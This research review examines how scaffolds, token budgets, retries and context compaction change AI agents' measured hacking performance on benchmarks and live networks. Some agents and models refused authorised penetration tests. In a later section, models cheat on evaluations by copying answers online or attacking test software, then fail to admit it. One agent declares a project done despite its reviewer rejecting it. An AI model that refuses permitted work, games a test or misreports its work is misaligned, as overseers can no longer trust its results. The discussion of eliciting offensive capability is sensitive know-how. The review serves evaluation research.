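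PentestGPT V2 had a median cost of $0.18 per task, while Codex with GPT-5.2 had a mean cost of $0.49. A few expensive failures can raise a mean considerably. Codex solved four in five tasks, at an average of $0.25 per solved task, so its median cost was probably much closer to PentestGPT V2's.

A second attempt closed the gap in solved tasks. Codex with GPT-5 solved 81 tasks in at least one of two passes, one more than MAPTA. With GPT-5.2 it solved 92, or 88.5%, compared with PentestGPT V2's 85%. This comparison favours Codex, because the specialised systems might also have solved more with a second attempt. If an attacker retried only the failed tasks, Codex's average costs imply a total of about $41 for the 81 tasks, nearly twice what MAPTA spent on its 80. The specialised systems' advantage in these tests was therefore largely efficiency, which matters less to an attacker with money to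 spend.

### A live university network

XBOW gives the agent a specific application to attack and confirms success with a flag. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a harder task, in which they had to decide where to look, what counted as a weakness and when to stop. The agents worked on a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines, which ten security professionals also tested. A researcher watched every agent and could shut it down.

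The team built a scaffold called ARTEMIS for the study. Its supervisor model keeps a task list and notes, and launches sub-agents with instructions written for each job. Another component checks findings before submission. When a session grows long, ARTEMIS summarises its progress, clears the context and continues. The researchers compared it with Codex and with CyAgent, the agent from the Cybench study.

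A submission earned points for technical complexity and for severity, with 8 severity points for a critical weakness and 1 for an informational finding. The total has no maximum, so only the difference in points has a clear meaning here, and that difference isn't comparable with percentage points on a benchmark.

| Scaffold | Model | Valid findings | Complexity | Severity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
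| ARTEMIS | Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents, mixed supervisors | 9 | 41.2 | 54 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 | 24.2 | 29 | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 | 12.6 | 26 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 10.6 | 13 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 | 7.4 | 12 | 19.4 |

On a real network, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 scored almost three times as much as CyAgent with the same model. On Cybench, the same two scaffolds and model scored 48.6% and 45.9%, a difference of one task in 37, which Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They had not expected a large gain there, because ARTEMIS adds planning and organisation rather than security knowledge. A scaffold can thus seem useless on CTF tasks and still help considerably on a real network, where the agent has to organise its own work.

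ARTEMIS's lead over Codex is less impressive. It made two more valid findings, and most of its 14.6-point advantage came from points for technical complexity, which the researchers deliberately rewarded more than ordinary penetration testing does. The same team designed the scaffold and the scoring system. The table has only one result for each combination of scaffold and model, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too few results to test for statistical significance.

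Persistence may account for much of the difference. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, though the researchers counted only the first 10. Codex stopped on its own in less than 20 minutes, and CyAgent in just under two hours. A few lines of code that restarted Codex and told it to look elsewhere might have narrowed the gap, but the comparison didn't include such a version.

Three other scaffolds found nothing. Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and MAPTA refused the task. Incalmo, which had greatly improved results on its designers' own simulated networks, stalled while exploring because its sequence of steps was too rigid. ARTEMIS used some of the same models as Claude Code and MAPTA and had no refusals, so the way a scaffold presents a task can determine whether the model attempts it. Treating those zeros as a measure of the models' ability would have been a serious mistake.

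ARTEMIS didn't bring out everything the models could do either. Lin and colleagues chose four weaknesses that humans had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then reran the GPT-5 version with various levels of hints. It found each one at least once. They conclude that its main difficulty was recognising promising patterns rather than exploiting them. A better scaffold might help with that, but the hints gave the model information that an attacker would have to discover.

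### Tournaments in which teams brought their own scaffolds

In March 2025, Palisade Research, whose plain agent had already reached 95% on InterCode-CTF, invited outside teams to enter AI agents in two hacking competitions. It expected several teams to draw out more of the models' capability than one team would. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports the results.

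The first event had 20 tasks in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), all of which an agent could solve on its own machine. A team called CAI entered a custom scaffold that had taken about 500 hours to develop, and solved 19. Palisade entered Claude Code with little more than a prompt about CTFs and also solved 19. So did a participant who had spent 17 hours adapting EnIGMA and Claude Code. Palisade's own ReAct&Plan agent solved 14.

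This is a striking result for off-the-shelf agents, but four of the seven entries tied at one task short of a perfect score, which left almost no room for any advantage from CAI's extra 480 hours or so to show. The teams also chose their own models, so the tie doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect.

A week later, the second event offered 62 tasks that were harder and more varied. CAI solved 20, Claude Code 5 and ReAct&Plan 2. But about two thirds of the tasks required the agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade had not designed its set-up to do, so Claude Code could fully attempt only about 21. If its five successes all came from those, it solved about 24% of them, compared with CAI's 32% of the whole set. The comparison is rough, because the tasks that needed a connection may have been easier or harder than the rest. Still, much of the 15-task gap between CAI and Claude Code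 could have come from the missing connection, which is unrelated to security expertise and would take far less than 500 hours to fix.

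## Larger token budgets, repeated attempts and context management

On XBOW, plain Codex needed only two passes to solve more tasks than either specialised system, and on the university network it stopped within 20 minutes while ARTEMIS worked for hours. With hardly any engineering, an evaluator can start another attempt, raise the token limit, or shorten the agent's history to make room for more work. If scaffold gains shrink as models improve, all of these changes should help newer models less. Repeated attempts do seem to help newer models less, but longer attempts have mostly helped them more, most clearly in hacking tests.

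### Getting stuck and carrying on

Extra tokens help only if the agent does something useful with them. Suppose an agent works in stretches of a million tokens. In each stretch it has a chance s of solving the task and a chance q of getting stuck for good, for instance by sending the same failing command over and over. The chance that it solves the task within t stretches is

s / (s + q) × [1 − (1 − s − q)^t]

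The table compares two invented models. Both have a 2% chance of solving the task in any stretch, and they differ only in how often they get stuck.

| Model | Chance of getting stuck, per stretch | One attempt of 10 stretches | One attempt of 50 stretches | Five attempts of 10 stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 18% | 9% | 10% | 37% |
| Stronger | 1% | 18% | 52% | 62% |

A token budget five times as large adds one percentage point for the weaker model and about 35 for the stronger. The weaker model has usually hit a dead end long before its tokens run out, so it does far better with five short attempts than with one long one. The stronger model gains less from restarting because it rarely needs to. However, the table overstates the benefit of restarting, because a new attempt discards everything the agent has learned, which may be most of the work in a long attack.

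Irregular, a company that tests AI models on security tasks, describes how models fail in realistic environments in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. They lose track of a plan over thousands of interactions, forget details of the network as the context window fills up, and persist with approaches that aren't working. Irregular adds that recent models with simple scaffolding can sometimes recover from straightforward dead ends.

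The report also records that the best models available scored near zero on Irregular's hardest private tasks until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular credits the rise to better reasoning, better training data and changes in scaffolding. Both the models and the scaffolds changed between data points, so the scores can't show how much each contributed.

### More attempts and longer runs for a weaker model

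Wei and colleagues measured how extra attempts and rounds affect the performance of Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a fairly weak open model. In their basic scaffold, the model solved 58% of 36 InterCode tasks with one attempt of up to 20 rounds. They then varied the number of attempts from 1 to 10 and the round limit from 10 to 30, on these tasks and on two harder benchmarks. More attempts and more rounds both raised the score considerably, but with diminishing returns.

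Earlier research often found that repeated attempts follow a curve of the form

pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the tasks. For a model that solves 58% of tasks at the first attempt, a is 0.54. If b were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the model would solve 84% within ten attempts and 95% within a hundred. If all tasks were equally hard and all attempts independent, ten attempts would solve practically everything. The real curve is flatter because tasks differ. The first few attempts pick up the tasks that the model solves often, and the ones that remain have a low chance of success each time.

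In longer runs, the agent often got stuck repeating one command, as the models in the government institutes' exercise did. Its history could also outgrow the context window because the scaffold didn't trim it.

Wei's team also had the model improve its own scaffold. In prompt refinement, the model read the record of its latest failure and added to the task instructions for the next attempt. This took only one extra model call per attempt and worked better than retrying with the same instructions. In workflow refinement, the model proposed new ways of organising the agent's planning, reasoning and tool use, was given each one's score on 54 practice tasks, and then proposed more. It found workflows that beat the original, but scores fluctuated considerably during the search. The search also took a lot of computation, because every proposal had to be tested before the agent attempted its real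 target.

The best of these methods raised Wei's team's InterCode score by more than 40%, to above 81%, for less than $36 of computing. Some of that increase comes from allowing more attempts. The baseline allowed one, while the improved score counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Palisade's 95% similarly allowed up to five attempts per task. Wei's team tested only one model, so they can't show whether a stronger one would gain more or less.

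### How compaction works

An agent's history grows with every command and result. Once it fills the context window, the attempt has to end unless the scaffold removes something. Early scaffolds dropped old material; InterCode's, for example, showed the agent only its last five commands. With context compaction, the model summarizes the old material before the scaffold removes it.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how its scaffold manages context. When the history passes 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among the models tested, the model summarises its earlier turns. The scaffold replaces those turns with the summary, and the attempt continues. This can happen as many times as the token budget allows.

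Suppose an agent has mapped a network, tried a dozen passwords and found a file it can't yet decrypt. A good summary keeps the map, the file's location and which passwords failed. If the summary leaves out the file, the agent may use the next million tokens finding it again. Compaction depends on the model's judgement of what will matter later, so it may well work better with a stronger model. McFadyen and colleagues used compaction in every run, so their results can't isolate its effect.

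The token budgets in these experiments sound enormous partly because they count what the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads its history every turn. An agent with a 100,000-token history reads 50 million tokens in 500 turns.

### Fifty million tokens

AISI and Irregular each tested how much scores on a selection of their private hacking tasks would rise with larger budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, they compared models released before November 2025 with models released that month. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. AISI's scaffold used compaction, and Irregular's used a similar method.

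Older and newer models both gained from larger budgets, but the newer ones kept improving at budgets where the older ones gained little. The newer models could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but were solved as the budget rose to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

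Individual attempts were fairly cheap. At AISI's limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At Irregular, the average ranged from under $1 for easier tasks to $20 for most hard ones, with a few tasks approaching $100. A full evaluation costs much more, because estimating a success rate takes many tasks and several attempts at each.

Since the older and newer models ran in the same type of scaffold, AISI infers that the ability to make use of a long attempt depends on the model, but it can't say exactly how much the scaffold contributed. The samples were large enough to show that token budgets matter but too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and the curves could shift with more data.

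Irregular proposes choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. When the budget is very small, almost every attempt fails, so each success is expensive. When it is very large, agents spend money on attempts that went wrong long ago. On difficult tasks, both organisations found that the cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget grew. The budget with the lowest cost per success helps estimate what attacks would cost, but it understates what a model can do, because some attempts succeed only with a larger budget.

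### The shape of the curve

In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million, which could move it across a threshold used in risk assessments.

Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is a 25-fold increase, or log₂ 25 = 4.64 doublings. Dividing the 25 added points by 4.64 gives 5.4 points per doubling. The success rate in percent at a budget of B million tokens is then

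5 + 5.4 × log₂(B / 2)

This formula gives a success rate of 17.5% at 10 million tokens and 35% at 100 million. Reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt, 48 times AISI's limit. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since it gives a negative success rate at 1 million tokens.

AISI later found a pattern that may explain the shape of the curve. It compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each task with the time a skilled human would take. When the human time doubled, the tokens needed rose by a factor of about 1.6 to 2. If a test's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of human time, each tenfold increase in token budget brings a similar number of new tasks within reach. The slope of the curve would then depend on the evaluator's choice of tasks as well as on the model.

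An evaluator also can't tell from an average success rate whether to use the tokens on one long attempt or many short ones. In AISI's illustration, 50 million tokens would allow 25 attempts at 2 million each. If the model had an independent 5% chance of solving each task on every attempt, 25 attempts would solve 72% of the tasks. If it always solved the same 5% of tasks and never any others, 25 attempts would still solve only 5%. AISI's models solved some tasks only above 10 million tokens, which suggests that some tasks need a long attempt, however many short ones an evaluator allows.

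The token budget also affects estimates of progress. AISI estimates how long a hacking task would take a skilled human if a model can complete it 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Over the past year, the estimate grew about 60% faster from model to model at the higher limit than at the lower one, which fits the finding that newer models gain more from extra tokens.

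### Longer attacks on simulated networks

Long attempts should help more on cyber ranges than on CTF tasks, because each step of the attack depends on earlier ones. AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. AISI points out that the person running the agent needs no particular technical skill to increase the budget.

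A better model made more difference than a bigger token budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate network, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8, nearly six times as many. Using ten times the tokens multiplied the number of steps completed by at most 1.6, assuming the 59% is a relative increase. The best single run completed 22 steps, equivalent to about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI estimated a human expert would need. On the industrial system, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps.

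Later runs on the corporate network show that larger token budgets can stop helping. McFadyen and colleagues report results for five models with up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at that limit, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, had levelled off. The researchers think Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack. According to AISI, no model finished the whole attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

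### Seven benchmarks

McFadyen's team, most of them at AISI, also tested six models on five benchmarks outside hacking. The models were three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI. All six used the same ReAct scaffold with compaction and made ten attempts per task. An agent could keep submitting answers, up to 999 times, until another model judged that it was repeating itself. In half of the attempts, the agent learned whether each answer was correct. The hacking results came from AISI's earlier runs, which used nearly the same rules.

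The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the top of the range that published evaluations typically use. The last column is calculated from the others and adjusts for the size of the budget increase.

| Benchmark | Subject | Increase in budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
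| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Per tenfold increase in token budget, TerminalBench gained nearly as much as FrontierMath. Its total gain looks negligible because its budget grew by little more than a third. HealthBench's score hardly changed, even with a budget 625 times as large. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, since it comes from only twelve tasks and the gains varied widely between models.

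All ten models that attempted AISI's 71 CTF tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The researchers set a low bar for improvement, a score rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. Still, no model had reached its best score, even with a budget that is large for the field.

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a task lets the agent use them, for example to search further, call tools or check its work. A hacking agent can run an exploit and see whether it works, whereas the models answering HealthBench's medical questions had no tools and could only reconsider what they had written.

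The team then examined why newer models score higher at large budgets. On the CTF tasks, newer models solved more tasks, solved them more consistently, and used fewer output tokens when they succeeded. Larger budgets help newer models more overall because these models can also solve harder tasks that take a long time, even though solving a given task with fewer tokens should make extra budget less useful on that task. On an old benchmark without enough hard tasks, the gain from a larger budget could therefore shrink, as other scaffold gains do when scores approach the top.

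Repeated attempts show a different trend. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, keeping the total number of tokens the same, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Averaged over the six models, ten short attempts did better on all five benchmarks. Scores rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three, where agents work in an environment that changes as they act.

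The advantage of ten short attempts over one long one was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did better with the long attempt. The invented models at the start of the section give reason to expect this pattern, but the evidence is thin. With only six models, even the strongest of the five correlations, on TerminalBench, could arise by chance about one time in 18. The comparison also excluded the hacking tasks, so it is unclear whether repeated attempts are losing value there.

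### The same model with a better memory

Context management made a very large difference on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores from September 2026 for the same model in different scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 in the standard scaffold, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% for about $19,000 in a scaffold that preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

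In July 2026, OpenAI reported that two similar changes tripled the ARC-AGI-3 score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The original scaffold discarded the model's reasoning and dropped the oldest part of its history, so the model struggled to learn from what it had already tried. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation and with overlong history replaced by summaries, so the two changes matched the conditions the model had been trained in. If developers increasingly train models for particular ways of managing context, a scaffold that treats every model alike could hold back newer models more than older ones.

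These results don't establish such a trend. Both comparisons changed two things at once, and OpenAI ran the earlier one on its own model. Astra's score rose by a factor of only 1.6, compared with 3 for the older model, but Astra started at 62.7%, so its score could not have tripled. Neither comparison involved hacking, though a long attack also requires an agent to remember what it has tried.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly attributes the gap between Astra's two scores to the software around the model, since both runs used the same model. But the second scaffold only let the model keep its own reasoning and gave it no information about the games. The uniform scaffold is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, while the higher score is a better indication of what Astra can do.

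### Does a larger budget count as a scaffold gain?

Limits such as token budgets are part of the scaffold, so raising one changes the scaffold. Someone judging how dangerous a model is has little reason to care whether a score rose because of better code or more tokens. The distinction matters a great deal when comparing two scaffold designs, because a difference in budget can be mistaken for a difference in quality.

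*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models scored much higher on *Terminal-Bench* in Codex than in another scaffold, Terminus-2, under the benchmark's default time limits. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. Codex had mainly made the models faster, but the default scores alone would have made this look like a gain in capability.

The effects of the budget and the rest of the scaffold sometimes can't be separated, because each may be useless without the other. Suppose a model has a context window of 200,000 tokens, and its history grows by 2,000 tokens per turn. Without compaction, the window is full after 100 turns. By then the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) tokens, or about 10 million. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million would add nothing, and neither would adding compaction with the budget still at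 10 million. Making both changes could raise the score substantially, and there would be no correct way to divide the gain between them.

A larger budget also doesn't help if the agent stops early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which gave agents several days to work on real research questions, reports that both runs used less than half of their budget for model calls. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, although its own automated reviewer had just rejected the paper. McFadyen's team avoided this problem with a scaffold that prompted the agent after each submission to refine its answer or try something quite different. Their gains from larger budgets therefore depended on a small piece of scaffold code as well as on the extra tokens.

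METR (2026) describes ability as a curve of score against expenditure, which can be money, time or tokens, and expects the curve to flatten sooner for agents than for humans on most current tasks. One way to measure a scaffold gain is therefore to compare two scaffolds' scores at the same expenditure. By this standard, Astra's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 is clearly a scaffold gain, since the score rose while the cost fell, but most of Codex's lead over Terminus-2 is not. The rise that AISI found between 10 million and 50 million tokens is movement along a single curve. It shows that a score from a small budget can fall well short of what the same model achieves in the same scaffold with a larger one, but not that a better scaffold would help newer models more.

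## How to tell a weak scaffold from a model's own limit

When a richer scaffold no longer raises a score, the model may have reached its limit. Several other causes would produce the same result, and each can be tested for in its own way.

| Possible reason for a small gain | Check |
|---|---|
| The model solves nearly all the tasks, or almost none | Use tasks it solves sometimes, and report the share of failures removed |
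| The model remembers the tasks | Use private or altered tasks |
| The model learned to work in a different scaffold | Also run it in the scaffold its developer trained it with |
| Engineers haven't yet adapted the scaffold to the new model | Measure again after they have had time |
| The richer scaffold does most of the work itself | Run it with a very weak model, or with none |
| All the scaffolds share a limit | Record why each attempt ended, then relax the limit |

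### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Reporting the share of failures removed helps when scores are near 100%, but a benchmark can also hide a scaffold's value when its average score is much lower. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock et al., 2026) examined the 38 tasks in Cybench and InterCode that have a solution in Python. Strong models of the time reliably solved 21 of them and almost never solved the other 17 within 200,000 tokens. Although the average is only about 55%, no scaffold can raise the score on the 21 easy tasks, and a modest improvement may not be enough to solve the other 17. Publishing the success rate for each task would show how many fall between these two groups.

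The same problem occurs near zero. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five models in five scaffolds on medical tasks. On workflows such as screening patients for clinical trials, the small model Gemma4-26B scored 0% or 1% in four of the scaffolds. But on tasks with a list of correct items to find, the share it found ranged from 20% to 32%. Partial credit can reveal a difference that pass-or-fail marking hides, which is one reason to count completed steps on a cyber range.

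### Tasks the model has seen before

A model that has memorized a task's solution may succeed in any scaffold. Palisade tested for this by asking for flags without a solution, but new tasks are a better check. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in five live hacking contests with unpublished tasks and compared the results with those on a public benchmark of tasks from 2017 to 2023. They ran three models in EnIGMA and in D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which a planner directs several helpers. Each agent had three attempts per task.

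| Tasks | EnIGMA | D-CIPHER | Points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 16.3% | 12.6% | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Live contests | 7.2% | 5.3% | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Scores on the new tasks were less than half as high as on the old ones. Lee and colleagues can't say how much of the drop came from memory and how much from difficulty. But if memory had been hiding EnIGMA's advantage, its lead should have grown on the new tasks, and it didn't.

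Published solutions can also make a scaffold look better than it is. When Lee's team added web search to D-CIPHER, its score on the public benchmark rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. In the records, the agent copied a flag from the web in 63 cases and used a published solution in 8. If the team ran all three models on all 180 tasks, the gain is 62 extra solves, so copying could account for nearly all of it.

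Evaluators can also alter old tasks. Honarvar and colleagues rewrote the code in 16 tasks so that it looked different but worked the same way, and tested 13 model configurations in a ReAct agent. The agents solved 98.0% of the originals and 97.3% after the researchers renamed everything in the code, so they evidently didn't depend on familiar names. When the researchers also inserted useless loops, conditions, functions and comments, the rate fell to 55.7%. This drop is poor evidence that the agents had memorized the originals, because the extra code made the tasks harder. Still, rewriting a saturated task takes little effort and can make it useful again.

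Private tasks avoid the problem only while they stay private. According to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), the company behind the XBOW benchmark commissioned original tasks and kept them confidential, but has since released them.

### Models trained in one scaffold

Developers often fine-tune (further train) open models on records of successful agent runs. Most public collections of these records come from a single coding scaffold, OpenHands. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, August 2026) reports how models trained this way perform in other scaffolds. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that two models solved before and after training on OpenHands records.

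| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| After training (SWE-Lego) | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| After training (Nebius) | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Training nearly doubled SWE-Lego's score in OpenHands but more than halved it in OpenCode. The model wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, so most of its attempts there contained no usable action. Someone who tested it only in OpenCode would have concluded that training had made it worse.

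Thangarajah and colleagues blame fine-tuning for this sensitivity to the scaffold, because scores varied by fewer points between scaffolds before fine-tuning. The Nebius results fit that explanation well, with a gain of 24.5 points in OpenHands and only 6.4 in mini-swe-agent. The SWE-Lego results fit it less well, because that model improved more in mini-swe-agent, where it had not been trained, than in OpenHands. The scaffold also mattered a good deal before fine-tuning, when Qwen3-32B's odds of success were 4.7 times as high in OpenHands as in mini-swe-agent. Most of the OpenHands scores come from earlier publications, so differences in set-up may have affected the comparison too.

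The team then trained another model on 576 runs recorded in Claude Code, each consisting of a plan followed by its execution. The model's score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. In Claude Code, asking the model to write a plan first added 5.4 points before training but only 3.0 afterwards, and it lowered the score by 0.6 points for a version trained only on the planning phase. The internalisation explanation predicts this decline, but in the other two scaffolds the planning step became slightly more useful after training. With 500 tasks, differences of two or three points may be chance, so the pattern only suggests that a model could seem to have outgrown a planning step in one scaffold but not in another.

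These were small open models repairing software, and the effect on the strongest models' hacking scores is unknown. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a finding that proprietary models do best in their own developers' agents. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model and scaffold and found that how such pairings ranked depended on the tasks, although it ran each task only once and didn't equalise budgets. The safest check is to test a model both in its developer's scaffold and in one that no developer could have used for training. For this reason, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) used a minimal agent written for the study.

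### Scaffolds that lag behind or do too much

AISI warned that scaffold engineers may need time to catch up with new models. Launch-day tests can't rule this out. Evaluators could compare all models at the same age, for example six months after release, or give engineers the same number of hours to adapt a scaffold to each model.

A scaffold can also do so much of the work that the model hardly matters. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a data-collection test in which the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The marking was also faulty, since invented data scored as well as correct data. When the researchers fixed the marking and left the decisions to the models, eight models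 scored between zero and 97.4%.

When a scaffold's own design holds the score down, the score stays about the same whichever model is inside. The scaffold's gain over a plain agent then shrinks by a point for every point the plain agent improves. The scaffold would really be less useful, but the smaller gain would not be a sign that the model had reached its limit.

### Limits that all the scaffolds share

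In Honarvar's study, 97.9% of failures ended at the 200,000-token limit, which would have applied to any other scaffold. Only 1.1% ended because the agent submitted three wrong flags.

A shared spending limit can also penalise one scaffold more than another. Lee's team stopped each attempt at about $3, and reaching that limit was one of the most common causes of failure. EnIGMA explored more than D-CIPHER, so it was more likely to reach the limit. EnIGMA's lead might have been larger with a higher limit.

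An agent can reach a limit and still fail for another reason. To find out whether the limit caused the failure, the evaluator has to relax it and run the same tasks again. When the government institutes' joint exercise doubled its token budget, for example, scores hardly changed. A missing tool is harder to notice, because no message at the end of an attempt names the tool the agent needed. The evidence is in the transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, commands and results.

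### What the transcripts show

AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, had each made ten attempts at each of 71 private CTF tasks in a ReAct agent. AISI anonymised the models as A1 to A4 from one developer and B1 to B5 from another. It read a sample of failed attempts, searched the rest for telltale phrases, and had another model label individual messages in some transcripts.

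| Fault | Where AISI found it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the task | At least 30% of B4's attempts, and some of B5's | Present the task differently, or use a version with fewer safeguards |
| Replying without using a tool | More than a quarter of messages from B1, B2 and B3 | Reword the prompt, or require a tool call |
| Giving up early | A1, B2 and B3 | Restart the agent or suggest a new approach |
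| Repeating itself | B1 | Detect the loop and interrupt it |
| Wavering between approaches | A4 | Keep a written plan, though this may not help |
| Hardly using its reasoning mode | A3 and A4, despite a "high" setting | Check that the setting works, then try others |

The repairs are guesses, apart from rewording the prompt, which AISI suggests. AISI cautions that its data don't show which faults would respond to different prompting or a different agent design. Malformed tool calls, which ruined SWE-Lego's score in OpenCode, were negligible here. The older B models often made no tool call at all. Each time, the scaffold told them to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered their context.

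B4's refusals were the most serious fault. The model often used the flag-submission tool to refuse, and called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. On seven of ten tasks that no model solved, it barely used the command line or Python. It seems to have refused some tasks nearly every time, so its score shows very little about whether it could have solved them. If B4 had instead refused 30% of attempts at random, it would almost never have refused all ten attempts at the same task, and the share of tasks it solved at least once might hardly have changed.

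Newer models had fewer of these faults. When AISI scanned ten unsolved tasks for signs of refusal or surrender, the newest models, A4 and B5, showed almost none. This gives some support to the claim that scaffolding gains shrink, since a scaffold can't help much by repairing faults a model no longer has. But a wider search still found a standard refusal in 10% of B5's transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%.

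A transcript can suggest that the scaffold caused a failure, but only fixing the fault and rerunning the tasks can confirm it. If the agent then succeeds, the earlier score understated the model's ability. If the agent has suitable tools, plenty of tokens and a clear view of the evidence but still misreads it in every attempt, the model's own limit is more likely the cause. Wang and colleagues found that their scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent gave an answer than in how good its answers were, so counting unanswered tasks separately is an easy first step.

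Checking transcripts is becoming cheaper. AISI paid about £30 to check 90 failed transcripts for one type of statement. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes guidance that CAISI and AISI wrote with other evaluators on how to build and validate such checks.

### Successes that shouldn't count

A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are genuine. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules, for example by looking up solutions online or attacking the test software instead of the target. Every model AISI checked on its hacking tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models didn't try consistently more or less often, and AISI thinks the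 details of a model's training matter more than its capability.

Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable. They didn't always acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore used another model to monitor the full record of actions, and also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. As far as AISI knows, no successful cheating remains in its published scores.

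Attempts are much more common than successes. CAISI searched its Cybench transcripts and found three cases where GPT-5 solved a task by finding the answer online, one where o3 did, and none for the other models it checked. The effect can be larger on other tests or under stricter rules. When Milner and colleagues counted only flags that followed a demonstrated attack, every model's score fell by 17% to 23%, and the ranking of the models changed. As on InterCode, the true inflation is probably smaller than that.

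Cheating can distort a scaffold gain as well as a score. A richer scaffold may give the agent internet access, and a longer attempt gives it more time to find a shortcut. Evaluators should apply the same rules when reviewing successes with both scaffolds, then recalculate the gain without the invalid ones.

### A crossed experiment

If scaffolding gains shrink as models improve, then a scaffold's effect depends on the model. Testing for this interaction requires running every model in every scaffold. Wang's team did this with five models and five scaffolds, running each combination three times on 107 tasks, for a total of 8,025 attempts. Together, the scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. However, the models weren't successive generations, and the tasks were medical.

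A similar experiment on hacking could use six models, three successive releases from each of two developers. Each would run in four scaffolds:

- a plain ReAct agent with context compaction
- each developer's own coding agent, used with both developers' models
- a specialised hacking system

Running each coding agent with both developers' models would help separate a scaffold's quality from its familiarity to the model.

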